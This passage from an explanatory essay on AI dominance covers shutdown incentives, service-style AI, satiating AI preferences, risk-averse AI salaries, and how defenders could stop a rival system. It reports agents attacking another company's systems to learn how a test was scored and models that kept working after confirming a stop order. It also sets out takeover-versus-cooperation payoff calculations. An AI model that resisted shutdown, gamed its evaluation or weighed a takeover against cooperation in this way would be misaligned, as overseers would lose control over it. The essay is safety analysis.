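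Leading well also differs from being in charge. *Being Smart Is Not Enough* found a correlation of 0.24 between mental ability and supervisors' ratings of leaders' performance. The correlation between mental ability and how high the leaders had risen was only 0.14, weak enough that it could be due to chance. *Genetics, leadership position, and well-being* found that holding a leadership position had a genetic correlation of 0.20 with intelligence and 0.40 with willingness to take risks.

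LeCun's "absolutely nothing" is therefore too strong, though intelligence is still a poor guide to who ends up in charge. But these studies compare people with other people, or animals with others of their species, so they don't show what happens when the gap in ability is enormous. Mech points out that any wolf parent dominates its young pups, which defer automatically. If an AI were as far ahead of people as adult wolves are ahead of pups, a weak correlation among human adults would give us little reassurance.

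### Control without ambition

An agent can seek control without enjoying rank. A surgeon who takes over an operation that is going badly may not enjoy giving orders and may just want the patient to live. "Dominance" can refer to a motive, an incentive or a result, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Sense of dominance | What it means | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanting to dominate | Being on top is one of the agent's final goals | A despot who enjoys being feared | Training that doesn't produce this goal |
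| Benefiting from dominance | Control helps the agent achieve some other goal | Russell's coffee robot, which switches off the person who might interrupt it | Removing the benefit, or making the attempt too risky |
| Ending up dominant | Greater ability or numbers leave others with little control | People, whose decisions now determine whether gorillas survive | Limits on how much people hand over, and on how many copies run |

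Pinker and LeCun's arguments are strongest against the idea that AI will *want* to dominate. Pinker also considers an AI that pursues one goal, such as acquiring energy, so effectively that it sacrifices others, such as human safety. In 2015 he answered that progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow", so engineers would have plenty of time to add safeguards. That answer is much weaker now because models have improved so quickly since then. OpenAI's agents didn't need a desire to dominate when they attacked another company's systems, apparently to find out how their test was scored.

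The drive to submit that LeCun proposes could also keep an AI from seeking control as a means to other goals, if the drive were strong enough to outweigh whatever the AI stood to gain. But an obedient AI could help its owner dominate everyone else, and people could still become dependent on the AI. Leaders who can no longer follow their advisers' reasoning may lose most of their control, even if they still make every final decision.

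Boudry would limit the goals themselves, so that an AI pursues its task only while it is running and always subject to further instructions. Boudry also suggests a rule that any resistance to shutdown sets the AI's reward to zero. But Russell's coffee robot already gets nothing if somebody switches it off before it delivers the coffee, so under this rule it would lose nothing by resisting. If there was any chance that its resistance would go unnoticed, it would do better to resist. The rule would work better if the robot got some reward for accepting shutdown.

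Boudry also describes today's language models as "completely indifferent" to being interrupted. That doesn't fit the tests by Biyani and colleagues, in which some models confirmed a genuine order to stop but kept working.

### Services and teams

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks researchers have pictured advanced AI too much like a person. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) says they usually imagine a mind inside an agent with its own goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. Real AI development mostly produces systems that perform services, which Drexler described in a 2018 EA Global talk as tasks that somebody wants done "in bounded time with bounded resources".

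A company looking for a new drug, for example, might use one service to search the literature, another to propose molecules and another to look for side effects. Together they could outperform any human team. But none would need a goal that outlasted its task, or more computing than its budget allowed.

An AI service without a survival drive stays in use because people keep paying for it. If a rival that sought more resources took its customers or its chips, the service would do nothing to stop it. Its owners, who have ambitions of their own, would have to resist, and they could use other services to detect and block the rival. Drexler expects that dangerous agents could still emerge fairly easily in a world full of capable services, so the owners might need to do this.

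Agents can also share a job as a team, with assigned roles and no alpha. Wolf families similarly divide their work, with the mother mostly caring for the pups and the father mostly finding food, and Mech saw no fights over who did what. A team of agents could still become dominant through its numbers, especially if its members acted in unison.

Whether copies of a model would work together depends partly on how they value each other's gains, as *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) discusses. Copies that didn't mind whether $5 went to them or to another copy would have good reason to work together as a single large agent. Copies that cared only about their own $5 would have less reason to, and people could more easily pay one of them to report the others.

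Unlike a single agent, a team can keep going when a rival disables some of its members. But if all the members are copies of one model, a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

### Wants that people can afford to satisfy

If training gives an AI desires its developers never intended, the developers could satisfy those that take little to meet. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, by Alex Mallen, compares such desires to hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can eat without stealing. Developers could likewise give a model that craves high scores a high score on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as nobody catches it doing anything dangerous.

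Mallen's developers might aim to give the model 99% of what it could hope to get by subverting them. If it has no larger ambitions, it should try to take over only if

*chance that the takeover succeeds > 0.99 × chance that the developers keep their promise*

A model that is 90% sure its developers will keep their promises needs at least an 89% chance of success, while one that is only 50% sure needs slightly less than 50%. A developer's reputation for keeping promises therefore makes the arrangement much safer.

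Identifying a model's preferences is the hardest part. When Mallen tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, it generally denied having any. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, with another $5 for completing the task, and Mallen made the donation. A model might also hide desires that would take more resources to satisfy than anyone could provide. Satisfying its smaller desires could then make matters worse, just as a regime that feeds its enemies gives them more time to organise a rebellion.

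"Can the AI be satisfied", part of the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that an AI that can be fully satisfied need not be *easily* satisfied. Its example is an AI that needs a whole solar system or galaxy to be content.

### An AI that prefers a salary

Most people would rather have a steady income than a small chance of ruling the world. Forethought proposes training a similar caution into AI, as an extra line of defence in case its goals turn out wrong. Its example AI values having *w* dollars at

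*u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)*

By this formula $100 is worth 0.63, $500 is worth 0.993, and no fortune is worth more than 1. Suppose the AI could attempt a takeover that has a chance *p* of succeeding and would leave it with nothing if it failed. The attempt is worth about *p*. If the AI cooperates, it expects with probability *q* that people will pay it the *x* dollars they promised, which is worth *q*(1 − e^(−0.01x)). The smallest payment that makes cooperation as good as a takeover is therefore

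*x = −100 × ln(1 − p ÷ q)*

| Chance that a takeover succeeds | Chance that people pay as promised | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | $12 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 95% | 90% | No payment is enough |

Forethought rounds the $393 up to $394, or about 10 cents a day. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would demand 98% of the universe in the same situation. An overly cautious AI is also a problem, because it might steal $10 if it was almost sure to get away with it, rather than work for a larger but less certain wage.

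Today's models are far less cautious than Forethought's example AI, which would swap an even chance of $20 million or nothing for a certain $70. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk. When the average value was $10 million, they would give up roughly 15%, accepting a certain payment of about $8.5 million instead. GPT-5.6 Sol went from zero on the small gamble to about 8% on the large one.

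Training can make models more cautious. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to avoid risk in low-stakes gambles. According to Forethought, this caution carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. Nobody can safely test whether it would carry over to a real opportunity to take control.

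This design offers some protection against a more resource-hungry rival that tries to recruit the AI. If the AI sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance that the rival will pay, it will turn the rival down even if the rival offers the whole universe, because above a few hundred dollars it cares almost entirely about who is more likely to pay. But if it expected the rival to win soon and stop its wages, *q* would fall, and the developers might be unable to offer anything that would keep it loyal.

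### When a hungrier rival appears

A modest AI may never start a fight for control, but another system could. The modest AI might also be reluctant to defend against it, because a satisfied AI has little more to gain and a cautious one may not want to risk its salary. If buyers prefer pushier systems, modest ones could also become rare.

However, a rival would have to defeat the modest AI's protectors as well as the AI itself. People with small ambitions keep their homes and savings despite thieves because police, courts and banks protect them. Similarly, the owners of modest AI systems could get a court to freeze a rival's accounts, or persuade suppliers to cut off its electricity and refuse to sell it chips. Forethought expects people to shut down AIs that they see using resources suspiciously, and would have other AIs keep watch. LeCun also argues that a specialised defender could beat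 a rogue machine with similar computing resources.

Whether others can stop the rival depends largely on how fast it grows. Suppose its resources start at 1% of what everyone else can use to stop it, and double every month while theirs stay the same. It will overtake them in less than seven months, so they have to notice it, agree on a response and act before then. If its resources double once a year, they have more than six years.

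Agreeing to act may be the slowest step. Stopping the rival benefits everyone, so each company has a reason to leave the work to the others, and the rival's owner may be making too much money to help. Governments can fine or close a company within their borders much more easily than they can remove a program with copies in dozens of countries.

The defenders also need enough power to win. A system that could find and disable any rival in the world would be dominant, even if it had no wish to be. Dividing the job among several systems with different owners would reduce that danger if the systems didn't collude, but it would probably slow their response.
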